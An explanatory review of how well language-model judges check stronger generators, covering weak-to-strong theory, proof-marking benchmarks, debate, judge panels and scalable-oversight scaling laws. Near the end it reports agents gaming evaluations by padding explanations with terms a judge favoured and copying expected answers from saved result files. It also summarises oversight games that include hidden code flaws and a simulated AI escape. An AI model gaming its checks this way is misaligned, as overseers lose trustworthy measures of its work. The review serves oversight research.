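The student beats the teacher if it filters out more of the teacher's error than its own limits add. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but a student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. These figures fit a teacher's error that splits into parts of 4 and 1, with the student's own limits adding 2. Filtering out the 4 leaves the student with an error of 1 + 2 = 3, while filtering out only the 1 leaves it with 4 + 2 = 6.

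A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much a student will learn from it. Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't always show which teacher is better, though some correct labels can. Their theorems cover linear learners, such as a simple model trained on top of fixed features. Fine-tuning a whole language model is more complicated, so the result explains how the effect can arise but doesn't predict its size.

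Other recent theory finds more ways for a student to outperform its teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that in some simple networks the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. Under other conditions the improvement is smaller or absent. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher. With a limited number of labelled examples, such a student can't copy the teacher exactly.

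These results are consistent with the experiments on over-optimisation, because the student has no influence on the teacher's labels. The teacher labels a fixed set of examples, so its errors don't change as the student trains. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes the examples, and the reward trains it to produce more of the kind that the judge overrates. A weak model may therefore be more useful for labelling a fixed set of examples once than for rewarding a generator over thousands of steps.

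*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than students trained on correct labels, and that confident wrong labels do the most damage when the new examples differ from those the teacher learned from. To address this, the paper uses the model's internal activity to learn which weak labels to trust.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed small image-recognition networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrected the teacher's wrong labels early in training but could get worse if training continued.

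## Tests against experts who marked each step

Most of the experiments so far compared final answers with an answer key, so a faulty argument that ended in the right number counted as right. A proof often has no final number to compare, so someone who understands the mathematics has to read the proof to find out how well a judge assessed it.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 52 people mark each step of 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The solutions had 1,860 steps and covered 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each solution took about 90 minutes to mark and another hour to review.

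A step counted as right only if its calculations were correct, it followed from the steps before it, and any theorem it used applied. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong even if its own logic was sound. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

### How many wrong steps the judges caught

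Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the same steps without a reference solution. The last column of the table combines the two error rates, given that 58% of the steps were right.

| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | All steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120B (open) | 95% | 62% | 81% |
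| gpt-oss-20B (open) | 93% | 57% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | 97% | 15% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 98% | 10% | 61% |
| A judge that accepts every step | 100% | 0% | 58% |

The best closed models were ahead of the best open ones, but some closed models did badly. GPT-4.1 caught only 14% of the wrong steps, far fewer than gpt-oss-20B, an open model small enough to run on a good home computer. Nearly all the weak judges failed by accepting almost everything.

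In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point and then treated them as identical. By the same reasoning, *x* and *x²* would be identical because both equal 1 when *x* is 1. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three generators judge their own solutions. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that a judge may not need to be as capable as the generator, which fits the idea that checking is easier than producing.

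However, this comparison is very easy to pass. A judge that accepts every step is right about all the correct ones, so it gets the same score as the generator. To score higher, a judge only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. In the table, Llama 3.3 70B beats the 58% mark while missing nine out of ten errors.

The results are less hopeful when the judge is weaker than the generator. Claude Sonnet 4 was poor at finding errors in solutions from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while all three judges caught Claude's errors most easily. The judges ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some minimum of that ability. Above that minimum, a weaker judge can still be useful, since gpt-oss-20B caught more than half of the wrong steps.

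Noticing that a solution is wrong is also easier than finding where it goes wrong. GPT-5 rejected at least one step in 94% of the faulty solutions when it marked every step, but it named the right step in only 63% when Pandit and colleagues asked it for the first wrong one. A resampling loop needs only the rejection, but self-refinement needs the error's location so that the generator can fix it.

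More reasoning before each verdict helped. The balanced F1 score of gpt-oss-20B, which combines the two rates in the table and is high only when both are high, rose from 60 at the model's lowest reasoning setting to 71 at its highest. A majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts brought no real improvement.

### Why average scores look better than single verdicts

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test that Google DeepMind built from its preparations for the 2025 IMO. The test contains 1,000 model-written solutions to 30 hard problems. An expert marked each whole proof from 0 to 7. Model judges saw only the problem and the solution, and sorted each solution into one of four groups: correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The groups were about the same size, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best judge,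 OpenAI's o3, was right 54% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 44% of the time.

Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro looked excellent in another of their tests. They used it to mark 14 models' proofs and compared each model's average mark with the average from experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones.

Part of the difference came from the reference solutions and marking guidelines that Gemini had in this test. The rest came from averaging over 30 problems, which cancels out many individual mistakes. Averaging can help a developer rank models, but a loop acts on one verdict at a time. Luong and colleagues recommend using the automatic marks to supplement human marking.

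A special version of Gemini Deep Think was the best proof-writer but not clearly the best judge. It earned 65.7% of the marks on the hard problems, compared with 20.5% for o3. As a judge, it put slightly fewer proofs in the right group than o3 did, but its average error in marks was slightly smaller.

### Training a judge to find real faults

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to build a better judge by training one on experts' marks. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the procedure:

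1. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs for problems drawn from a pool of 17,503 competition problems. Experts scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. Reinforcement learning trained a judge to list a proof's faults and then score it. The closer its score was to the expert's, the larger the reward.
3. Experts scored the judge's criticisms, and DeepSeek trained a second model to do the same. This model checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score.
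4. DeepSeek trained the judge further, multiplying its reward by the second model's score.
5. The judge's scores then served as the reward for training a generator. The generator also had to criticise its own proof, and earned more for admitting a fault than for falsely claiming that the proof was correct.

The second model is there because a judge can give a bad proof the right score for an invented reason, which the reward in step 2 would not penalise. With the second model in place, the average quality of the judge's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second model produced both the reward and those quality figures, so some of the rise could come from the judge learning to write criticisms that this model rates highly, whether or not they are better.

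As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the judge needed new labelled examples. DeepSeek automated most of the labelling. The judge criticised each new proof many times, and the second model checked every criticism that reported a fault. If the second model confirmed enough of the harshest criticisms, the proof received their score. If it confirmed none, the proof counted as correct. DeepSeek discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human marking, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

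For the final test, one model both wrote and judged the proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work.

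This is good evidence that a loop's limit can rise if the judge improves along with the generator. But it covers only 24 contest problems, and it measures the whole system rather than how often the judge accepts a faulty proof. Also, if every criticism misses the same fault, the proof is automatically labeled correct, and the next judge learns to accept that fault.

### How judges did in 2026

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as judges on 888 model-written proofs for problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral exams. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. A model then compared each judge's explanation with the expert's, and its assessments matched those of people 96.7% of the time.

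| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

If half of a generator's proofs were valid, unlimited resampling would raise that share to about 75% with GPT-5.5 as judge and about 61% with Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are probably too low for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues picked plausible proofs on which another judge kept changing its verdict. Models released since July 2026 may also do better.

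The last column shows that about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Checking verdicts against an answer key can't reveal this. Suppose a judge correctly rejects the solution that puts the chance of both fridge alarms failing at 0.04%, but gives the rounding as the reason. The generator will then fix the rounding and keep the false assumption that the alarms fail independently.

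Kong and colleagues also compared judging with proving on 31 of the doctoral-level problems. Across 11 models, better provers rejected more invalid proofs (correlation 0.78) but also tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49), so some of their apparent skill may be strictness. In the full set of proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid ones, 94 of them over points that the experts considered harmless. It also missed structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, that it rarely makes itself. It accepted 25 proofs by other models with such errors, while only 2 of its own 94 failed proofs had them.

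The study's strongest evidence that a weaker judge can work comes from a 35-billion-parameter model that Kong and colleagues trained in much the same way as DeepSeek's. Before this training, the model was far worse than GPT-5.5 at writing proofs. After training on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs and 1,200 repaired ones, and with all eight of its verdicts required to agree, it accepted 79% of valid proofs and rejected 85% of invalid ones. On the same proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 63% of the valid ones and rejected 80% of the invalid ones. The comparison used only 94 proofs, so the difference in rejections comes from a handful of proofs.

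*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with 48 experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours marking over 1,300 university-level proofs and passed 67.7% of them. DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate, at 72.2%, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It failed 12.3% of the good proofs and passed 39.6% of the bad ones. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the bad proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. Llama's scores also rose slightly with the amount of mathematical typesetting in a proof, while GPT-5.2 Pro's did not.

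Small judges tend to be too lenient here as well. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, small open models accepted faulty olympiad proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than frontier models did, but the two groups rejected good proofs at similar rates. The judges sometimes repeated the flawed reasoning and endorsed it. They also sometimes identified a missing argument, supplied it themselves and accepted the proof as if the generator had included that argument.

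### Medicine, law and physics

Expert marking can also expose the reverse problem, where good reasoning leads to a wrong answer. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that noted signs of a blockage at the outlet of a baby's stomach, then diagnosed one further down, in the small intestine. Model judges gave the response full marks, while the physicians gave it none.

The study collected 142 cases in which physicians had given a model's work on rare diseases a failing score. GPT-4o-mini gave 48% of them a passing score, and a small specialist medical model passed every one that it scored. The judges had been given the correct diagnosis, so not knowing the answer can't explain these passing scores. But all four judges were small or old, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

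*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, compared three current models as judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with three human annotators. The models agreed with the annotators' consensus 96–98% of the time on whether a required step of legal reasoning was present, but on how thorough the steps were, the correlation was only 0.16 to 0.33.

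Neither result means much, because the marks hardly varied. The annotators agreed with each other 97% of the time on whether a step was present, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.14.

In physics, *PhysElite* (2026) averaged the marks of three frontier models that had reference answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average differed from an expert's mark by 0.07 to 0.12, depending on the type of answer. An average error of 0.1 could mean that every mark is off by about 0.1 or that one in ten is completely wrong. A loop could work much better with the first kind of error than with the second.

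### When experts disagree

A judge can't agree with experts much more closely than the experts agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to six olympiad problems and had two experts mark each of the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. They scored 0.76 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and large differences count most. Every model scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best scored 0.53 without them. The exact gap between models and experts is uncertain because the study used only six problems and people planted the errors.

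Some disagreements between model judges and experts are about standards rather than mathematics. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses research-level mathematics, the model judge tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant, though experts reviewed only 44 proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges were harsher than experts in complex analysis, where experts let standard steps go unstated, and more lenient in combinatorics. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of science and logic problems, avoids such disputes by keeping only the labels that a majority of its three annotators agreed on, but this probably removes many of the hardest cases for a judge.

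The experts' marks may not be fully independent of the models. The annotators for *Hard2Verify* could use language models as aids. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the marking criteria for *QEDBENCH* and was then one of the judges. However, experts revised the drafts, and the study found almost no sign that judges favoured their own model families.

Experts also miss errors, and they will probably miss more as generators improve. A judge that finds an error the expert missed is marked wrong, as can happen with an answer key, so on the hardest proofs these tests could make a careless judge look better than a careful one.

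## Experiments on helping a weaker judge

DeepSeek improved its judge by training it on experts' marks, and a correct reference answer helps a judge with questions it can't solve. Both methods need experts or known answers, which developers often don't have. Researchers have therefore tried other kinds of help, such as arguments from stronger models, extra judges and newer training examples. In many of these experiments, the judge was at least as capable as the generator, so the gains may not carry over to a weaker judge.

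### Arguments from stronger models

In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Each debater is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would miss alone.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps a weaker judge answer questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and three rounds of argument. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine.

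| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Arguments from one model as well | 54% | 78% |
| A debate between two models as well | 76% | 88% |

The single model argued for the wrong answer half the time. Making it more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, whereas making the debaters more persuasive raised it.

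These judges lacked the story but were otherwise as capable as the debaters. A genuine quote can settle a question about a story, and the judge only has to read it. A judge that has all the facts but can't solve the problem needs an explanation it can follow. In the example of the two fridge alarms, a debater could quote the sentence about the shared battery to a judge that hasn't seen it. If the judge has read that sentence and still assumes that the alarms fail independently, the debater has to explain why the battery matters.

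Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of judge on nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated itself, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. When the judge lacked a text that the debaters had, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Giving the judge the text helped more than debate did.

Debate helped much less on tasks such as maths and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-3.5 did slightly better after reading a debate than when answering alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to use the arguments.

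In other cases, the strong model argued for its own answer, which is closer to how a generator behaves. Without an opponent, it convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, judges became much better at rejecting its wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones.

### A critic in the loop

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models in a set-up much like a generator and judge loop. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its answer. The same model, acting separately as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then read everything and gave a verdict. The comparison runs had no critic.

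The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and the gain in macro-F1 from adding the critic. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Generator solves | Judge solves | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
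| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | no clear gain |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | no clear gain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | grid puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | grid puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The judge was weaker in all five pairs. In the three that improved, the critic reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed false rejections.

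The difference in solving ability doesn't explain which pairs improved. Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-20B were each about 9 points behind their generators, but only the Qwen judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better at recognising right answers than the judge was alone, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the five pairs can't show which one matters more.

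Further rounds of argument made no difference, so one critique provides the whole benefit. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A developer who trusts the strong model could therefore use the critic's verdict and leave out the weaker judge. The judge is more useful if the strong model might argue dishonestly, but the experiment doesn't test that case because these critics were free to say what they believed.

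The critic also shares the generator's blind spots because it is the same model. It mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat those mistakes.

### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how a weaker model's chances of winning change as its opponent gets stronger. They used four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch another model. In one, the overseer looks for a flaw that the other model has hidden in a program. The others were debate, the party game Mafia and a simulated escape from an AI company.

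Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, for each role in each game. If the overseer's rating is *E_G* and its opponent's is *E_H*, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game wins one time in eleven. But the gap in a particular game can be larger or smaller than the gap in general ability. In debate, judges with more general ability won more often, while debaters with more general ability gained almost nothing. In the programming game, general ability helped the model that hid the flaw more than it helped the overseer, because a more capable model was more likely to write a flaw that worked, though it was no better at hiding it.

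One way to oversee a much stronger model is to work in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer beats an equally strong opponent 76% of the time, a 200-point rating advantage, and that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. Against an opponent 500 points stronger, the overseer wins 15% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three steps, the overall success rate drops to 16%, so adding steps eventually lowers the chance of success.

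Engels and colleagues calculated that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability, stepwise oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the simulated escape. These rates fell further when the system being overseen was stronger. The debate figure may be less impressive than it looks, because they modelled the game on Kenton and colleagues' design, in which a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time.

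These rates show that the same gap in general ability can matter much more in one task than in another. They don't predict how often a weak judge will catch an ordinary generator's errors, because an ordinary generator isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### More judges

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used a method called Weaver to combine 33 language-model judges and reward models into one score. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picked one.

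| How the system chose an answer | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver did much better than the plain average largely because it gives more weight to the more accurate judges. It estimates their accuracy mostly without an answer key, from how often they agree. Let *b* be the share of answers that are right, and *T* and *F* each judge's true positive and false acceptance rates. If two judges' errors are unrelated, the chance that both accept an answer is

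$$P(\text{both accept}) = b\,T_1T_2 + (1-b)\,F_1F_2$$

Suppose half the answers are right and two judges each accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Both will accept an answer 45% of the time. Two judges that accept 60% of answers at random would both accept an answer only 36% of the time, so the extra agreement is a sign of accuracy. With many judges, there are enough of these equations to estimate every *T* and *F*. Weaver needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate *b*.

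The method can give wrong results when judges make the same mistakes, because those judges also agree more than chance would predict. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored sorting questions by the share of answers that were right, but a developer without an answer key could only estimate that share.

"Weak" in the Weaver paper's title means that the judges make mistakes, not that they are less capable than the generator. The largest judge had 72 billion parameters, slightly more than the generator. In a smaller version of the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and no judge was larger than 8 billion parameters. Weaver reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer.

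The clearest example of a small judge is a 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on answers from the 70B generator. Its training data came from other questions in the same benchmark, so it might do much worse on a new kind of task.

### Why extra judges can add little and still help

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli reaches a much less encouraging conclusion about combining judges. Nine models from seven developers decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The ground truth was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the overlap in the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

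$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be worth about 2.6. Using models from different developers barely helped, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers.

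The panel also did not clearly outperform its best member. It scored 72.0% on one set of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best judge, and fell behind that judge by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two other sets. Giving more accurate judges more weight made almost no difference.

Weaver did better partly because it had more choice. Kohli's panel had to decide every question, and when the judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, far less often than when they were unanimous. Weaver had 100 answers to each question and had to return only one, so it could pick an answer that the judges strongly agreed on.

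Weighting the judges also matters more when they differ in quality. The success rates of Weaver's judges differed by up to 37.5 points, while Kohli's judges had error rates between 28% and 36% on the main test. Weaver's gains did shrink as it added judges. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to shared biases on hard questions, which fits Kohli's result.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, combined 21 judge set-ups into a panel. Their errors were correlated, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual set-up. The correlation was stronger within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing model.

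These experiments do not show that a panel of weak judges can catch a strong generator's most convincing errors. Kohli's judges classified fixed examples, and Weaver's judges were often about as large as the generator. Weighting the judges differently also cannot reveal an error that all of them miss.

### More computation

A developer can also use more computation on a single judge. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had a model write many answers, check each one and return the best. With enough computation, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on popular reasoning benchmarks above those of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model judged its own answers, so the judge was as strong as the generator.

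In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, generating more answers also made the judging more accurate. One likely reason is that a larger set is more likely to contain a correct answer that is easy to confirm. Comparing answers helped too, because errors are likely to be where the answers differ. One of the paper's prompts has the judge quote a solution sentence by sentence and comment on each one, which makes it harder to skip a step.

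Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested a self-checking method with Llama 3.3 70B that chose from 100 answers. On all four benchmarks, the chosen answers' accuracy was within one percentage point of the first answer's. They also found that asking each of Weaver's judges several times brought modest improvements, but adding different judges worked better.

Extra computation should help a weaker judge with mistakes that come from haste or chance. It is less likely to help if the judge makes the same false assumption every time, such as treating the two fridge alarms as independent.

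### Answers that are easier to check

A developer can train the generator to write for the judge instead of improving the judge. Elasky and colleagues report that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained strong models to write solutions that a small judge could evaluate, with the aim of making the reasoning easy to follow. The judge in this work was actually weaker than the generator.

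Zhao and colleagues found that long written reasoning helps a model solve problems but is harder to check than other styles of answer. A model could therefore reason at length and then rewrite its solution for the judge.

For the two alarms, such a solution might state separately that the battery is flat on 1% of nights and that both alarms fail for other reasons on about 0.01% of nights. A weak judge could check each figure and then the total without having to identify the cases itself.

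But a solution can be easy to follow and still be wrong. The one that multiplies 2% by 2% has only one calculation, and a judge that overlooks the battery will find it very clear. Elasky and colleagues similarly point out that this kind of training optimises for readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. If the judge's approval were the only reward, the generator could learn to write convincing errors, as happened in the experiments on training with human feedback. The training therefore needs to reward correctness as well as clarity.

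### Judges trained on newer answers

Developers can train a small model to judge, but new generators may make mistakes the judge has never seen. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from four weak generators, most of them older, and tested the judges on answers from five stronger ones. The weak generators solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the strong ones 42–50%. In each test, the judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same generator and had to choose between them.

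Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges, using three methods for each. All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on those answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Before they were trained as judges, two of the three models were clearly weaker than all the strong generators. Llama-3.1-8B solved 23% of the problems and Ministral-8B solved 26%. Their results therefore apply directly to a weaker judge, although the training may have changed how well they solve problems.

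The stronger generators' answers don't seem to have been inherently harder to judge, since eight of the nine judges trained on them did better on them than on the weak generators' answers. The drop probably came from a mismatch between the answers judges were trained on and the answers they had to judge, which training on new examples can reduce. The updated judges also remained useful for older generators. On the weak generators' answers, their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of judges trained on the weak generators' answers.

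New questions sometimes caused a larger problem. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions that had not appeared in training, by up to 10.2 points, even though the same generators wrote the answers. A developer who updates a judge therefore needs new questions as well as new answers, and a reliable way to label them. DeepSeekMath-V2 automated most of that labelling, whereas Singh and colleagues had an answer key.

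### Judges with limited powers

A developer can also limit the harm a judge does by restricting when its verdict counts. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) let a judge overrule the majority answer only if it had specific evidence.

They give the example of a question about the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup. A model correctly names Qatar, then says its capital is Dubai. The conclusion follows from the steps, so a judge may give the answer a high score, but any document that gives the capital of Qatar would contradict it.

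Their rule for questions about documents works as follows:

1. The most common of four answers is the default.
2. The judge's preferred answer replaces it only if that answer appears word for word in the documents and the default doesn't.
3. If neither appears, the system can use a newly written answer, called a repair, that does appear.

After fixing the rule, Zhang and colleagues tested it on 30 new questions. The most common answer was right on six, the judge's unrestricted choice on three, and the rule's choice on eight. The rule replaced the default on eight questions and never turned a right answer into a wrong one. On a larger set of 300 questions, the rule scored 17.3%, compared with 15.3% for the most common answer and 15.7% for the unrestricted judge.

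Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to the limits on what the judge can overrule. But four of the eight replacements in the smaller test were repairs, which weren't available to the unrestricted judge, so some of the gain may come from having an extra answer to choose from. On arithmetic, the rule scored 58.2% and the unrestricted judge 56.8%, but the rule doesn't use the judge's preference there. It returns a separately calculated and checked answer if there is one, and otherwise the most common answer.

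The judge was also larger than the generator, with 7 billion parameters against 3 billion, so the experiment doesn't show how the rule would work with a weaker judge. The rule should still apply, because its restriction doesn't depend on the judge's ability. A bad judge can do harm only when the documents contain its wrong answer but don't contain the right default.

However, the evidence test passes a wrong answer if the document happens to mention it, such as "Dubai" when a document about Qatar mentions flights there. It also fails a right answer that is worded differently from the document. The rule is hard to apply to a design document or an essay, where there may be no short answer to look up.

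### Programs as judges

Running code or a formal proof checker changes the problem more than any of these remedies, because the verdict no longer depends on a model's ability to recognise a right answer. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. It can check proofs it could never find, and confident writing from a better generator doesn't affect its verdict.

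Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe Lean as a perfect judge with limited use, because not every mathematical proof is in a form it can process. Running code is more widely useful, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

Someone must still check that the formal statement or the tests match what was intended. A generator could prove in Lean that if two alarms fail independently on 2% of nights each, both fail on 0.04% of nights. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't cover alarms that share a battery, because their failures aren't independent. A simulation that treats those alarms as independent would have the same fault, however many nights it simulated.

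Checking a theorem's statement is often much less work than checking its proof, since a theorem stated in one line can take many pages to prove. A weak judge may therefore be able to check the statement even when it couldn't follow the proof. But it can still miss a false assumption, especially one it shares with the generator.

Tests have similar problems. Elasky and colleagues ran debates about BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and found tasks where the written instructions conflicted with the tests. They used the debates to help build a corrected version. So even when a program gives the final verdict, a critic can help by questioning what the program tests.

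If the generator writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. A model that assumes the alarms are independent could write code that returns 0.04% and a test that expects 0.04%, and the code would pass.

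## Reports from systems in use

Companies rarely publish measurements of how well their generator and judge loops work. *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* (Wahi, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of what goes wrong. It covers several months of running AI agents that improved by rewriting their own instructions.

### Agents that learned to satisfy the judge

Most of Wahi's agents reviewed contracts. In each cycle, an agent worked through a set of test cases, and a model judge or a scoring program marked the results. Another model, the optimizer, then rewrote the agent's instructions to fix the failures, and the loop kept the new version if the score didn't fall. No one retrained the models, but the loop could keep any change that raised the score, regardless of why it did.

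One judge compared an agent's explanations of contract faults with a human reviewer's, and it favoured explanations that used certain stock terms. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt to require a fixed passage full of those terms at the start of every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying faults. The training experiments showed the same over-optimisation, but this system changed only a prompt.

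In early tests, agents could open files, including saved results that contained the expected answers, and some agents copied those answers. On six sets of cases, these agents scored 100%. Without access to the files, they scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

A mistake in the answer key exposed the copying. One of the 47 contract cases required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No agent would do that without copying, so a perfect score meant that something was wrong. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases.

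A stronger judge would not have prevented the copying, since the copied answers matched the key. It would not have prevented another of Wahi's failures either. A faulty program had recorded some contract violations as acceptable, so when an agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the system counted that as an error, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

### Six rounds of tuning a judge

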